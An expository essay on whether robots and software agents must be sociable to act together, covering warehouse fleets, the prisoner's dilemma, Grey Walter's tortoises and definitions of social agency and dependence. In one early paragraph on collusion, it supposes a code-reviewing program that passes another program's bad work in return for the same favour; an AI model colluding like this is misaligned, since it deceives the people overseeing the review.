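# Sociability and Cooperation Among Robots as a Precondition for Collective Machine Action

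## What does it mean to say that machines must be sociable before they can act together?

In the study of robots and software, sociability is a machine's capacity to treat other machines as agents, not only as obstacles or sources of data. Some researchers hold that machines can act as a group only if the members have this capacity, but others have built groups that appear to act together without it. The disagreement is partly about what machines can do and partly about what "social" and "collective" mean.

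An *agent* is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions towards goals without step-by-step instruction. "Robot" usually means a physical machine, though many writers use it for software agents too. A *language-model agent* chooses its actions using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can use tools and exchange messages. Several agents acting in a shared environment make up a *multi-agent system*, whatever their goals. They need not help each other or even detect each other.

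### Traffic jams and joint work

The largest everyday example is in warehouses. Amazon's low, wheeled robots drive under shelves, lift them and carry them to workstations, where workers take out the goods. By October 2026 the company owned more than a million robots, most of them for transport, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Amazon's robotics chief. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes such a warehouse floor as a network of fixed locations joined by one-way links. Each robot has a position, a heading, a destination and perhaps a load. It can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. A central coordinator assigns the tasks.

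When hundreds of robots share a floor, each one's movements delay others, causing congestion, deadlocks and "traffic waves" that nobody programmed. These jams are *collective behaviour*, which *Cooperative Mobile Robotics* (Cao, Fukunaga and Kahng, 1997) defines as any behaviour of agents in a system with more than one agent. *Collective action* is narrower, because the group must direct its behaviour at a result that it pursues together. A customer's parcel looks like such a result, but it is unclear whether the fleet pursues it or the coordinator pursues it by means of the fleet.

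Philosophers also find it hard to say what distinguishes people acting together from people acting in parallel. Two strangers who happen to walk down a street at the same pace may move exactly as two friends on a walk do. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, report that four decades of research have produced a broad consensus that the difference should be sought in states of the agents themselves, such as a shared intention. If that is right, a fleet of delivery robots that lack the relevant states does not act collectively, even if its deliveries arrive on time.

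*Coordination* means fitting one's actions to those of others, for whatever motive. A robot that waits at a crossing to avoid a collision coordinates. *Cooperation* means acting to further another agent's goal or a shared one. Cao and colleagues found few explicit definitions of cooperation in robotics, and those few differed. One was based on a common interest, another on interaction (usually through communication), and a third on results such as saved time. Their own definition requires only that some mechanism increase the system's total utility on a task set by a designer. The robots' motives are irrelevant under this definition, and Cao and colleagues cite experiments in which robots could cooperate to move large objects without knowing of each other's existence.

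*Collusion* is cooperation that the people responsible for the agents did not want. For example, a program that reviews code might pass another program's bad work in return for the same favour later. Because collusion differs from other cooperation only in being unwanted, a capacity that makes machines better at cooperating may also make them better at colluding.

### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

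Two robots meet head-on in an aisle wide enough for both. They can pass if both keep right or both keep left. In a *coordination problem* like this one, more than one arrangement would work, no agent gains by departing from an arrangement that the others follow, and the agents must settle on the same one. Cao and colleagues treat robot traffic as a conflict over space that designers can resolve with traffic rules, priorities or communication. A keep-right rule installed at the factory would solve the problem in the aisle, and the robots would need almost no social ability to follow it.

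A *social dilemma* is harder. Everyone is better off if everyone cooperates, yet individual rationality may lead to defection, which means withholding cooperation. This informal definition comes from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict involving AI systems. The standard two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose robots A and B belong to rival firms that share a loading bay. Each robot can spend time clearing its crates out of the other's way or leave them where they are. The scores measure what each firm built its robot to maximise, with A's score first.

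| | B clears its crates | B leaves its crates |
|---|---|---|
| **A clears its crates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A leaves its crates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B clears its crates, A gets 3 points for clearing its own and 5 for leaving them. If B leaves its crates, A gets 0 for clearing and 1 for leaving. A therefore scores more by defecting, which here means leaving its crates, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each. Taking turns at exploiting each other would not help either, because it would earn them 5 points a round between them, against 6 for steady cooperation.

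Each robot could predict the other perfectly and still defect, so the result does not depend on a misunderstanding. A single message ("I'll keep right") solves the problem in the aisle, but in the loading bay a promise to cooperate changes none of the four scores, and a robot that only maximises its score for the round would make the promise and break it. Teaching material on cooperation from the Cultural Evolution Society uses a version that shows the incentive to defect more clearly. A helper gives up *c* to provide the other player with a larger benefit *b*. Whoever withholds help keeps *c*, whatever the other player does.

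All this concerns a single round, and repeated meetings can change the calculation. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) used a mathematical model and a computer tournament to show that cooperation through reciprocity can get started "in an asocial world". This is a problem for the view that sociability is a precondition for cooperation, since here it looks more like a product of it. A defender of that view can reply that reciprocity is already a modest social skill, because an agent has to respond to how its partner behaved earlier.

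### From the tortoises to distributed AI

The question is almost as old as autonomous robots. William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small wheeled "tortoises" named Elmer and Elsie and was showing them to the press by December 1949. Cao and colleagues date this work to the mid-1940s. Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, went through the archives of Walter's institute and gives good reason for a later date. Walter's son was certain that his father had not mentioned robots when discussing his work in the spring of 1948.

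Each of Walter's tortoises had a photocell, a touch contact and two vacuum tubes. Walter wired the headlamp to the steering motor, so it shone only while the motor was turning the front wheel and the photocell in search of light. When the photocell picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped, the headlamp went out and the machine drove towards the light at full speed. When two tortoises faced each other in the dark, each headed for the other's lamp, which put out its own. With both lamps out, the machines lost their targets and began searching again, which turned the lamps back on. Walter wrote in 1950 that this mutual oscillation ended in "a stately retreat".

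A typed manuscript in the archive, from 1953 or later, describes such a meeting as "the formation of a co-operative and a competitive society". The cooperative part was the dance. The competition began when a light went on in the hutch where the tortoises fed, and both machines jostled for the entrance. Writers generally attribute the phrase to Walter, as Dawson does in LibreTexts' *Robotic Moments in Social Environment*. Holland cannot be sure that Walter wrote the manuscript, though Walter must at least have approved it, and he suspects that its description of the dance is misleading. The tortoises carried candles so that a long-exposure photograph would record their paths, and the candles were bright enough to attract them, so the headlamps were probably not the whole cause of the dance.

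Even taken at face value, the episode shows very little social behaviour. Elsie's circuits could not distinguish Elmer from a lamp or, after a bump, from a chair leg. Dawson describes the meeting as a simple behavioural loop, in which each machine's movement changes the light that reaches the other. The meeting was collective behaviour by the definitions above, though an onlooker called it "co-operative".

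Research on distributed artificial intelligence took up the coordination of several intelligent programs in the early 1970s. Cao and colleagues note that it dealt mainly with software. Roboticists became very active in the late 1980s, and by 1995 they had published well over 200 papers on cooperating mobile robots. The designers of the early software systems had sidestepped the prisoner's dilemma by assuming that all the agents had a common interest. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) dropped that assumption. Rosenschein recalls in the Hebrew University's *Early Research in Multiagent Systems* that he and Genesereth coined the name "benevolent agents" for the components of the older systems. Their own agents had disparate goals and a mechanism for making deals, and in some interactions communication let the agents coordinate a mutually beneficial activity that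 would otherwise have been impossible. Without built-in benevolence, designers had to explain why one agent would help another.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Machines must be sociable before they can act together" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

It can mean that sociability is part of the definition of collective action. On this view, machines without it may produce a result between them, as raindrops produce a flood, but they do not act together. Counting successful deliveries cannot refute this, because a defender can always answer that the deliveries were not collective action. A case would count against the claim if the defender accepted the case as collective action before anyone looked inside the members, and the social capacity then turned out to be missing. If the defender answers every such case by adjusting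 the definition, the claim cannot be refuted, but it becomes empty. A workable definition of collective action that does not require the capacity would also count against the claim. Butterfill and Sinigaglia seek something close to this for humans, an account based on the notion of a collective goal and neutral about the mechanism behind it.

Engineers more often mean that sociability is needed in practice. *The Social Life of Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM around 2010, says that to function as a team, robots "must learn to negotiate". Putting one robot in charge would be easy enough in principle, the article says, but a fire or a rockfall can destroy the leader. Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked with NASA on teams of robots for planetary exploration, wanted the robots to take turns overseeing particular tasks and instructing the others. The robots also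 could not wait for constant instructions from Earth, because a signal takes up to 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars and they could be in contact with Earth for at most three hours a day. Simmons's team therefore explored a design in which the robots would work largely by themselves and ask the human staff for help when they needed it. Parker (2008), in *Multiple Mobile Robot Systems*, likewise judged fully centralized control often unrealistic, because it creates a single point of failure and because a central controller can rarely collect the state of the whole team fast enough.

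A single group that lacks the capacity but reliably does work that needs a group would refute this version. Amazon's fleet may be one. Its robots take their tasks from a coordinator, and when Amazon announced a 10% improvement in their travel time, it credited a better traffic-management model, not new social skills in the robots. But a warehouse with one owner and a mapped floor is an easy setting. The fleet refutes only the claim that sociability is needed everywhere. Robots may still need it where no central controller can survive or keep up, which is the case Simmons had in mind. One might also object that the social work still happens, but in the coordinator. In 1997, Cao and colleagues knew of no published comparison that directly supported the supposed advantages of decentralized teams, such as fault tolerance and the ability to grow.

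The most modest version of the claim is that sociability makes collective action more likely or more effective. Refuting it would require comparisons, with the same machines and the same task, in which the more sociable groups do no better. A single counterexample would not be enough. Parker reports general agreement that communication can greatly improve a team's performance. Even a little information can make a significant difference, while more can overload the channel and bring no further benefit. This supports the modest claim only if communication counts as sociability, which is doubtful because a robot that broadcasts its position once a second communicates only in the sense that a lighthouse does.

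### Castelfranchi's thesis

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi gave the claim its strongest form in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997). He argued that nobody can reduce collective action to individual action, or even connect the two, "unless one passes through the social character of the individual action". On this view, any explanation of how the actions of individual machines produce the action of the group must include what makes those individual actions social.

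Castelfranchi builds that step from a few basic ideas. Agents share a world, so the actions of one help or hinder the goals of another. An agent *depends* on another when it needs the other's action to reach its own goal. An agent that acts on beliefs about another's mind performs what he calls weak social action. In strong social action, it also wants the other to believe or do something. The two most important moves are *goal delegation*, in which an agent leaves part of its plan to another, and *goal adoption*, in which an agent takes on another's goal because the other has it. He uses these to construct commitments and contracts, and then exchange, cooperation, group action and organisations. He restates the view in *Healing social sciences' psycho-phobia*, where delegation and adoption are the "basic atoms" of all of these.

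Suppose a robot cannot lift a pallet alone. If it only steers around a second robot, its action is not social. If it waits because it expects the second robot to want the aisle clear, its action is weakly social. If it asks for help in order to give the second robot the goal of lifting, its action is strongly social. If the second robot takes on that goal because the first one has it, this is goal adoption. When the two robots then lift the pallet, in Castelfranchi's view, only their beliefs and goals explain why this was one lift by two robots rather than two movements that happened to coincide.

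Castelfranchi's sense of "social" includes competition, so a football robot that feints to mislead a defender is acting socially. He complains that people confuse "social" with "collective", since a single agent can act socially towards another that does nothing in return. In his view, social goals in the members' separate minds sustain joint activity, and he rejects the idea that a group has a shared mind.

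His other claims in the same paper are more guarded. He says that "important levels" of coordination and cooperation require agents with beliefs and intentions, so other levels may not. He adds that cognition, communication and agreement are not enough to produce cooperation, and that even agents that plan and deliberate need forms of cooperation that emerge without anyone designing them. This is hard to reconcile with the main thesis. If cooperation can emerge among agents that don't consider each other's goals, then either it is not collective action or "social" must be defined broadly enough to include it. Swarm robots, which are large groups of simple machines that follow local rules, raise the same problem, as did the tortoises Elmer and Elsie. The tortoises had no beliefs about each other's minds, so if social action requires such beliefs, their dance was not a joint action. But if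 steering by another machine's lamp is enough, then two vacuum tubes can make a machine sociable, and the precondition rules out almost nothing.

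## How has the capacity to be social been defined for robots and software agents?

Whether Elmer and Elsie were sociable depends on what sociability requires, and researchers' definitions vary widely. The least demanding require only that machines affect each other repeatedly, while the most demanding require each machine to understand its group's norms and react when another member breaks them. A precondition for group action should be something a machine can have before it meets another machine. Some definitions meet this requirement, but others describe a capacity that a machine can get only from an existing group.

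### Social towards people

Roboticists who call a machine "social" usually mean that it deals with people. Tohoku University's *social robotics* page, for example, uses the phrase "robot sociability problem" for the coexistence of humans and robots. Skillicorn, Billingsley and Williams (2018), in *The Design Space of Social Robots*, quote a 2004 definition under which a social robot communicates with humans and follows the norms those humans expect of it. They base their own definition on prediction instead of norms. A robot is social if it has models of the humans around it, can update those models, and can infer from them which tasks need doing and how much each one matters.

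A robot that navigates a busy pavement counts as social even if it never addresses anyone, because it has to model how people move. The self-driving cars of 2018 did not count as social because they treated a pedestrian as a moving object, much like another vehicle. A social car would infer from a man's movements that he was drunk and use that to predict his next steps.

Skillicorn and colleagues add that robots also need models of other robots, because they will encounter them, share work with them and learn from them. But their definition does not include this requirement, and they classify a warehouse management robot as intelligent but not social. A fleet of robots that understood one another perfectly but ignored people would not count as social under this definition.

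In *Merging sociality and robotics through an evolutionary perspective*, Diana, Cañamero and colleagues (2024) propose studying robot sociality from the bottom up, by letting robots interact with each other and watching what social behaviour appears. They observe that social robotics mostly works from the top down, with designers modelling a complex social behaviour and installing it, usually for the benefit of a human user. They suggest starting with hormones, because they want a mechanism that many kinds of animal share, including distantly related ones, and that regulates complex social behaviour and helps the animal adapt.

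In a 2014 simulation, artificial hormones that rose and fell with circumstances controlled a set of competing agents. One agent was physically larger than the others and always became dominant. Sometimes it sought out smaller agents to push around. The smaller agents learned that they reached resources more often in a group. Being in a group also raised the hormone that suppressed their fear of collision, and a few times a group tried to push the large agent out of the way.

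To an observer, this behaviour looks like a gang standing up to a bully, but the description involves no messages and no beliefs about what the large agent wanted. Diana and colleagues offer no definition that would settle whether it is social. They treat the nature of sociality as an open question that such robots may help to answer, so definitions have to come from the people who build and theorise about software agents.

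### A common language, and a reason to use it

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, surveyed what researchers meant by "agent" and found that most could accept four properties. An agent acts without direct human intervention, responds to its surroundings, takes the initiative, and has *social ability*, which means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, "via some kind of agent-communication language", a common format for messages such as requests and answers. In one of their imagined examples, freak weather knocks out a country's air-traffic control, and the computers of neighbouring countries negotiate among themselves to take over its flights.

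This definition is practical because an engineer can check it by reading the message log. It is also easy to meet. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a description of message-exchanging agents that "can be as simple as subroutines", which are short pieces of a program that do one job when called. They list benevolence, which the designers of the early systems had assumed, and truthfulness as separate attributes that some researchers add. An agent that haggles and lies therefore still has social ability if it does so in the agreed format.

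Jennings gives a stricter version in *Agent Software* and credits it to the same survey. Under this definition, agents interact "when they deem appropriate", to solve their own problems and to help others with theirs. Each agent needs at least a way to tell others what it requires and an internal mechanism for deciding when to interact. That mechanism must cover both the requests the agent makes and those it receives.

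The second half of that requirement matters more than the first. Jennings describes an assistant for the engineers who run an electricity network. One agent diagnoses faults on the high-voltage lines, another plans how to switch off a section safely, and a third locates lightning strikes, which are a good clue to where a line has failed. A fourth agent supplies the others with readings from the network. If it only passed on readings whenever another program requested them, it would satisfy the first definition. To satisfy the second, it would also need some way of judging whether to answer.

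Jennings thought that agents would also need persuasion and negotiation in open settings such as the internet, where designers cannot know in advance which programs their agent will meet. He also warned that agents that are free to refuse may fail to manage their dependence on each other, and the whole system may lock up. This version of social ability therefore does not guarantee successful group action and can hinder it.

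### Beliefs and goals about other minds

Castelfranchi thought it was a mistake to equate communication with social action. In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, weak social action requires only beliefs about another agent's mind, and strong social action requires only goals about what the other agent will think or do, so neither requires a message.

Suppose robots A and B share one charging point, and B is moving towards it. If A extrapolates B's path and brakes, it is treating B as a moving object. If A concludes that B wants to charge, and uses the time to deliver another parcel, its action is weakly social. If A parks in front of the charger so that B will believe it is occupied and leave, its action is strongly social, even though A has sent no message. Sending a message does not by itself make an action social, since the charger could broadcast "busy" without acting socially.

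Beliefs about another agent's mind let a robot predict behavior that it could not predict from the agent's path alone. If a fallen crate blocks B's route, a robot that only extrapolates B's path will expect B to stop at the crate, while a robot that believes B has the goal of charging will expect it to come around by another aisle. Castelfranchi also distinguishes reactive from anticipatory coordination. Both robots in this example anticipate what B will do, but only the second does so by considering B's goal, which shows why anticipation alone does not make an action social.

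*Artificial social intelligence* (Conte, 1999) builds on Conte's work with Castelfranchi on how agents depend on one another. It defines social intelligence as a general capacity to reason about and change mental states, one's own and those of others, in order to interact and act intelligently among other agents. Conte warned against equating this capacity with niceness, because an agent can use it to deceive, manipulate and exploit, and against reducing it to the ability to communicate, which depends on it. She also warned against attributing it to the system as a whole, because it belongs to the individual agent and is "an individual precondition, or prerequisite, for social and collective phenomena to occur".

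That is nearly the claim this report examines, but the same article contains an exception. Designers can build a convention into agents as a fixed constraint on their actions, like the keep-right rule in the warehouse aisle. Conte accepts that the result is collective even though the agents need no social intelligence. These agents lose autonomy, however, because they cannot decide whether to follow the convention. An agent that can decide has to represent the convention and reason about it. Her precondition therefore applies to agents that choose for themselves, and has little bearing on machines whose designers have already made the choices.

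One of Conte's examples shows that an agent may communicate well and serve its users but still be unacceptable to the other parties it has to deal with. Several online CD stores banned Bargainfinder, an early program that shopped for its users, possibly because its aims did not benefit any particular store.

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*, still hold that a sociality including both people and machines requires artificial agents to have something like a "theory of mind", the ability to learn what others believe and want. They also keep Castelfranchi's older starting point, a shared world in which agents interfere with each other. This condition is weaker, and any two machines in the same room are likely to meet it.

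### The minimally social agent

Philosophers have tried to define what makes something social by its behaviour, without deciding what goes on inside it. Fernández Castro, Hakli and Clodic (2020), in *What does it take to be a social agent?*, start from Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which an observer explains and predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They add a *social stance*, in which the observer also considers norms and roles. For example, a robot crossing a room towards the exit might go round two people who are talking, even though there is plenty of space to pass between them. A norm against walking between people in conversation explains the detour, while the robot's desire to leave does not. If explanations of this kind keep improving the observer's predictions, the observer may call the robot a social agent.

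To deserve this treatment, a thing has to meet five requirements:

- An observer can make sense of its behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions.
- It can tell other agents from mere objects, and it behaves differently in their presence.
- It tends to seek interaction and shows some interest in what others do.
- It understands its own and others' behaviour in the light of social norms, and adjusts its own to fit.
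- It evaluates what others do against those norms and responds, for example by blaming them, asking for reasons or refusing to cooperate.

The second requirement is close to the view of the sociologist Max Weber, who held that an action is social insofar as its meaning for the agent takes account of others' behaviour. The third contradicts Conte. Chimpanzees can use their understanding of others to manipulate them, but Fernández Castro and colleagues hold that "proper sociality" requires more than that. The robot that parks in front of the charger to mislead another acts socially in Castelfranchi's sense, but by their definition it would also need an inclination to seek company.

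Norms are harder to justify as a *minimal* requirement. Fernández Castro and colleagues concede that sociality can arguably exist without norms, but they include norms because they are so pervasive in human social life, and probably in that of some animals. That does not make norms necessary, and robots in particular might be social without them.

The five requirements do not include consciousness, because it need not show in behaviour, or speech, because many animals interact socially without it. Nor do they include the sophisticated capacities for collective intentionality, roughly the ability to have aims as a "we", that human joint action depends on. A machine could therefore meet all five and still be unable to act jointly as people do. On this account, sociality might be necessary for collective action but would not be sufficient.

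### A map of who uses whom

d'Inverno and Luck, in *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action*, took up Castelfranchi's programme and asked for a different kind of knowledge. They distinguish an agent that acts socially within its surroundings from a *sociological agent*, which has a model of those surroundings, including the relationships among the agents in it.

When robot A uses a forklift that has no goals of its own to move a pallet, they call this an *engagement*. If A instead directs a loading program, and the program directs the forklift, the two engagements form a chain with A at its head. A *owns* the forklift if A comes before it in every chain that includes it, so A loses ownership once robot B starts using the forklift for its own deliveries. *Cooperation* occurs only between autonomous agents, when one generates a goal and others adopt it.

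With this map, A can sort its plans. A plan is *self-sufficient* if it involves only A itself, things that A owns and neutral objects, and A can carry it out without regard to anyone else. A plan that needs the shared forklift is not self-sufficient, because it affects B. A can then try to persuade B to share or give up the forklift, take it without permission, or look for another forklift or plan. The *least-fuss* plans are those that affect the fewest autonomous agents.

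The list includes taking without permission, so a sociological agent need not be considerate. It does know whose work it is about to disrupt, whereas an agent without the map would find out only when B complained, however good its message formats were. d'Inverno and Luck conclude that social agents must be sociological to be effective. They argue from the definitions and report no trial comparing agents with and without such a map, so the conclusion is plausible but untested.

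### From having a capacity to belonging to a group

Conte located social intelligence in the individual, whereas more recent definitions start from the group. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, builds up to human-like intelligence through a chain of definitions, two of which concern dealing with others. A *collaborative agent* has a shared goal, which Rosenbloom defines as a goal of an organisation. A *socialized agent* is a member of a society who is aware of its culture, including the rights and responsibilities of membership, and acts appropriately within it.

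The definitions of collaboration and socialization don't refer to each other, so either can occur without the other. Two robots with a common goal collaborate even if neither has ever dealt with rights or responsibilities. Rosenbloom defines an organisation as a collection of agents that is itself an agent, and a society as an organisation with authority over its members. A machine therefore cannot be socialized until it has a society to belong to, and that society is already a collective agent. Socialization in this sense cannot be the precondition that explains how the first group agent formed, unless the machines had already been socialized in human society. It could still explain how a group stays together or takes in newcomers.

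A machine can meet Rosenbloom's definition on its first day if its designers have taught it the culture well. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) instead defines "AI socialization" as a process in which sustained interaction within a society made up only of AI agents changes an agent's observable behaviour. The definition excludes drift that would have happened anyway and change with an outside cause. A chatbot that starts to write like the agents around it because its owner has rewritten its instructions, or because they are all discussing the same news, does not count as socialized.

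An agent that behaves appropriately from the start and never changes therefore counts as socialized under Rosenbloom's definition but not under Li and colleagues'. If an agent picks up bad habits from its peers, Li and colleagues would call it socialized, but Rosenbloom might not, because his definition requires appropriate behaviour. Li and colleagues' newer definition is easier to test because it refers only to behaviour, though it is hard to show what an agent would have done without the contact.

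Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, defines "artificial sociality" as the totality of relational patterns that emerge when artificial agents interact repeatedly. This definition sets no requirements for individual agents, such as consciousness or a human-like point of view, and Bülbül does not conclude that AI systems have a society. One kind of artificial sociality is the "artificial social fact", a concept he adapts from the sociologist Émile Durkheim. It is a pattern that arises from repeated interactions, cannot be reduced to the behaviour of any single agent, and can then shape the behaviour of other agents. An example would be a naming convention that a population of language-model agents settles on without instruction and that newcomers then adopt.

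Sociality defined this way is close to what roboticists call collective behaviour. Saying that machines need it before they can act together is almost the same as saying that they must interact before they can interact in a particular way. Social facts, such as conventions, give the claim more content, because an established convention may make later joint work possible. But the group produces the convention, and its members may not have needed any social capacity to do so.

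### Can machines share meaning?

Several of these definitions mention beliefs, understanding or awareness, and a sceptic can deny that machines have any of them. Jelinek, Glauner and colleagues (2026), in *The Post-Turing Condition*, apply this doubt to meaning, which they argue arises between subjects rather than within a single mind. The subjects must orient themselves towards the same object and be able to go on disagreeing about it, because none of them has complete access to the world. Today's language models handle only representations, the statistical patterns in what people have written. Future machines with senses and a standpoint of their own might compare their representations of an object, notice where they differ, and either negotiate or let the difference stand. Jelinek and colleagues call this "synthetic sociality", but hold that the agents would still settle what they refer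 to and align their actions without "meaning proper".

Two warehouse robots might both label a puddle "hazard" and steer round it. If one mistook a shadow for a puddle, the other would send a correction. A sceptic would accept that they coordinate but deny that either of them means anything by "hazard".

A functionalist, who holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, will ask what the robots lack, since they use the label to change their routes, warn each other and correct mistakes. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who considers it legitimate to credit a machine with beliefs when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Castelfranchi's *Minds as social institutions* argues similarly that people who play a role "wear" a mind, the set of beliefs and motives that the role prescribes, and that collective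 action needs mental contents that are "shared and/or ascribed". If ascribed contents are enough, a robot's partner may not need a mind that satisfies the sceptic. But something still has to ascribe those contents, so the requirement moves to the other robot.

McCarthy's test of legitimacy is too permissive by itself. Yoav Shoham, whom Wooldridge and Jennings also quote, pointed out that one can coherently describe a light switch as a "(very cooperative) agent" that transmits current whenever it believes that we want it to. The description is consistent with everything the switch does, but it is useless because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler account. Functionalists therefore add that an ascription must explain or predict better than the alternatives.

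This deals with the switch, but the better engineers understand a machine, the less they need to speak of its beliefs, so a robot might seem to lose its social capacity once people understand how it works. Wooldridge and Jennings reply that a complete mechanical description of a very complex system may be available but impractical to use. That reply suits language models well, since nobody predicts a chatbot's next remark by working through its billions of parameters by hand.

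The sceptics' argument also has a gap. If meaning arises from relations among subjects who attend to a common object, machines in those relations would seem to meet the condition, unless only humans can be subjects. Jelinek and colleagues say that humans share a physical nature that machines lack, but they do not explain why meaning should depend on it. Both sides expect the puddle to stay free of tyre tracks. They disagree about whether the robots act together in the full sense, but this gives an engineer no reason to expect a worse result.

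### Four simple systems

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same machines.

In the first of four systems, two thermostats share a room. One runs a heater whenever the air is below 21°C, and the other runs an air conditioner whenever it is above 19°C, so at 20°C both machines run and counteract each other. In the second system, robots cross a floor, tracking and avoiding anything that moves near them, whether it is another robot or a moving crate. In the third, delivery robots trade jobs by message. A robot with an inconvenient parcel offers points to any robot that will take it, and another accepts if the points exceed its own travel cost. The rules never change, and the robots keep no record of each other. In the fourth, chatbots read a forum and post replies under instructions from their owners.

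| What the definition requires | Thermostats | Collision avoiders | Job traders | Forum chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacts through an agent language | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also judges when to ask and when to help | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Acts on beliefs about other minds (weak social action) | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Acts on goals about other minds or actions (strong social action) | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
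| Meets the five requirements of a minimally social agent | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Has a map of the relationships around it | No | No | No | No |
| Knows a society's culture and acts fittingly in it | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Has changed its behaviour through contact | No | No | No | Mostly no |
| Takes part in a pattern of repeated interactions | Yes, if they are agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

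The thermostats pass only the last test, because they share a world, hinder each other, and produce a pattern that neither produces alone. Even this pass is qualified, since Bülbül has AI-based agents in mind and a thermostat hardly counts as one. A functionalist might say that the heater's thermostat "believes" the room is cold, but not that it believes anything about the other thermostat, because it would do exactly the same if the cold came from an open window. The heater runs for longer because of the air conditioner, which could look like a change through contact. But it has not adapted, because it still responds to any given temperature as it did when it was made.

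The same substitution shows that the collision-avoiding robots have no sensitivity to agents as agents and no beliefs about minds, because they would respond to a rolling crate just as they do to another robot. They pass the last test because their swerves affect one another and can build up into traffic patterns. A small redesign would change their results in the table. If each robot recognised other robots and predicted their movements from their likely destinations, the robots would arguably show weak social action. They would then resemble the pavement robot of Skillicorn and colleagues, with machines in place of people, though they would still lack a language and norms.

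The job traders are social under definitions based on communication, but may not be under definitions based on minds. Their offers and acceptances are messages in an agreed format, which satisfies Wooldridge and Jennings's definition. They also weigh each request against their own costs, and a robot that accepts a parcel helps another while earning points, which satisfies the stricter version in Jennings. Whether they perform social action in Castelfranchi's sense depends on whether a robot making an offer has a goal about another agent's action. The offer is meant to get another robot to do something, but perhaps only the designer has that goal, and the robot merely sends a number when its costs pass a threshold. Similarly, a robot may treat an acceptance as information about what another robot is willing to do, or as just another input. Shoham's objection to the light switch supports the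 simpler reading, because "offer the job, and hand it to whoever accepts" describes what the traders do briefly and completely.

The traders fail the remaining tests for individual agents more clearly. If one trader accepts a parcel and dumps it behind a shelf, the others will offer it the next job on the same terms, so they neither evaluate nor sanction one another. They have information about prices but not about who is using which forklift for what. Rosenbloom requires awareness of a culture, but the traders follow the rules of the exchange only as built-in constraints. Contact has not socialized them either, since after a thousand days of trading they respond to an offer just as they did on the first day. As a pattern of interaction, however, their market is a good example of what Bülbül describes.

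The chatbots use ordinary language, which surely counts as "some kind of" agent language. It is less certain that they meet the stricter version of the definition, because a chatbot may choose which posts to answer without solving any problem of its own or helping anyone. The sceptic and the functionalist disagree about whether the chatbots have beliefs and goals about other minds. When a chatbot writes that another poster seems worried and tries to reassure it, the sceptic sees only words arranged as people arrange them, while the functionalist attributes to the chatbot a belief that the poster is worried, because this predicts its next reply better than any practical alternative. Shoham's objection is much weaker against the chatbots than against the traders.

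It is similarly doubtful whether forum chatbots meet the five requirements. They can recognise other posters, seek replies and rebuke those who break a rule. But they may not adjust their own conduct to norms, since Li and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook, a large forum for language-model agents, mostly ignored the community's feedback. That finding is also the reason for "mostly no" in the row on contact. A chatbot could probably describe the relationships on its forum if a user asked, but it can post replies without keeping the map that d'Inverno and Luck have in mind or using it to choose its plans. On culture, the chatbot may well know the forum's rules and write appropriately because of its training. However, Rosenbloom's society must itself be an agent, and a forum with no goal of its own may not be one.

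The chatbots have at least as strong a claim to be social as the job traders when judged by criteria based on minds, norms and culture, and often a stronger one. But only the job traders, of these four systems, reliably complete work together.

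## When does one machine have a reason to help another?

The job-trading robots carry each other's parcels because they earn points for it. Without the points, a robot that was free to refuse would need a different reason to carry another robot's parcel. Designers can build that reason in, as they did with the "benevolent agents" of the early systems. A machine with only its own goals is a harder case, and Castelfranchi's account starts from what such a machine cannot do alone. Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) argued in *Foundations for interaction* that any theory of interaction among autonomous agents, including their reasons for pursuing social goals, presupposes a theory of how the agents depend on one another.

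### Needing another robot

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2022 version, an agent has the *power* to achieve a goal if its skills and resources let it do so, in a given context and at a given time, with a probability above some threshold. It lacks the power if the probability falls below a second, lower threshold. Agent *x* depends on agent *y* for an action towards a goal when *x* has the goal, the goal requires the action, *x* lacks the power to perform it, and *y* has that power. This dependence is objective, because it holds even if neither agent knows about it. A looser definition also counts cases where *x* could act alone, but less conveniently.

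Suppose a warehouse has two robots, a lifter with a fork but no camera and a spotter with a camera but no fork. The lifter's goal is to bring crate 12 to the loading bay. It cannot find the crate but the spotter can, so the lifter depends on the spotter, which so far has no reason to help.

If the spotter also has the goal of getting crate 12 to the bay, each robot needs the other for the same goal, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call *mutual dependence*. They regard it as the basis of true cooperation, because a robot that withholds its help defeats its own goal. This reasoning is correct when both robots are indispensable, but less clear in a larger group. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish AND-dependence, in which an agent needs all of several others, from OR-dependence, in which any one of them will do. If five spotters could each find the crate, each has some reason to leave the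 search to the other four, so the crate may stay where it is even though all the robots share the goal of moving it.

In *reciprocal dependence* the robots have different goals. The lifter needs the crate found, and the spotter needs a fallen panel lifted off its charger. Neither has any interest in the other's success, but each can give the help the other needs, so the natural arrangement is an exchange. The exchange can fail because the robot that is helped first can drive off without helping in return. If both must decide at the same moment whether to do their share, they face the prisoner's dilemma.

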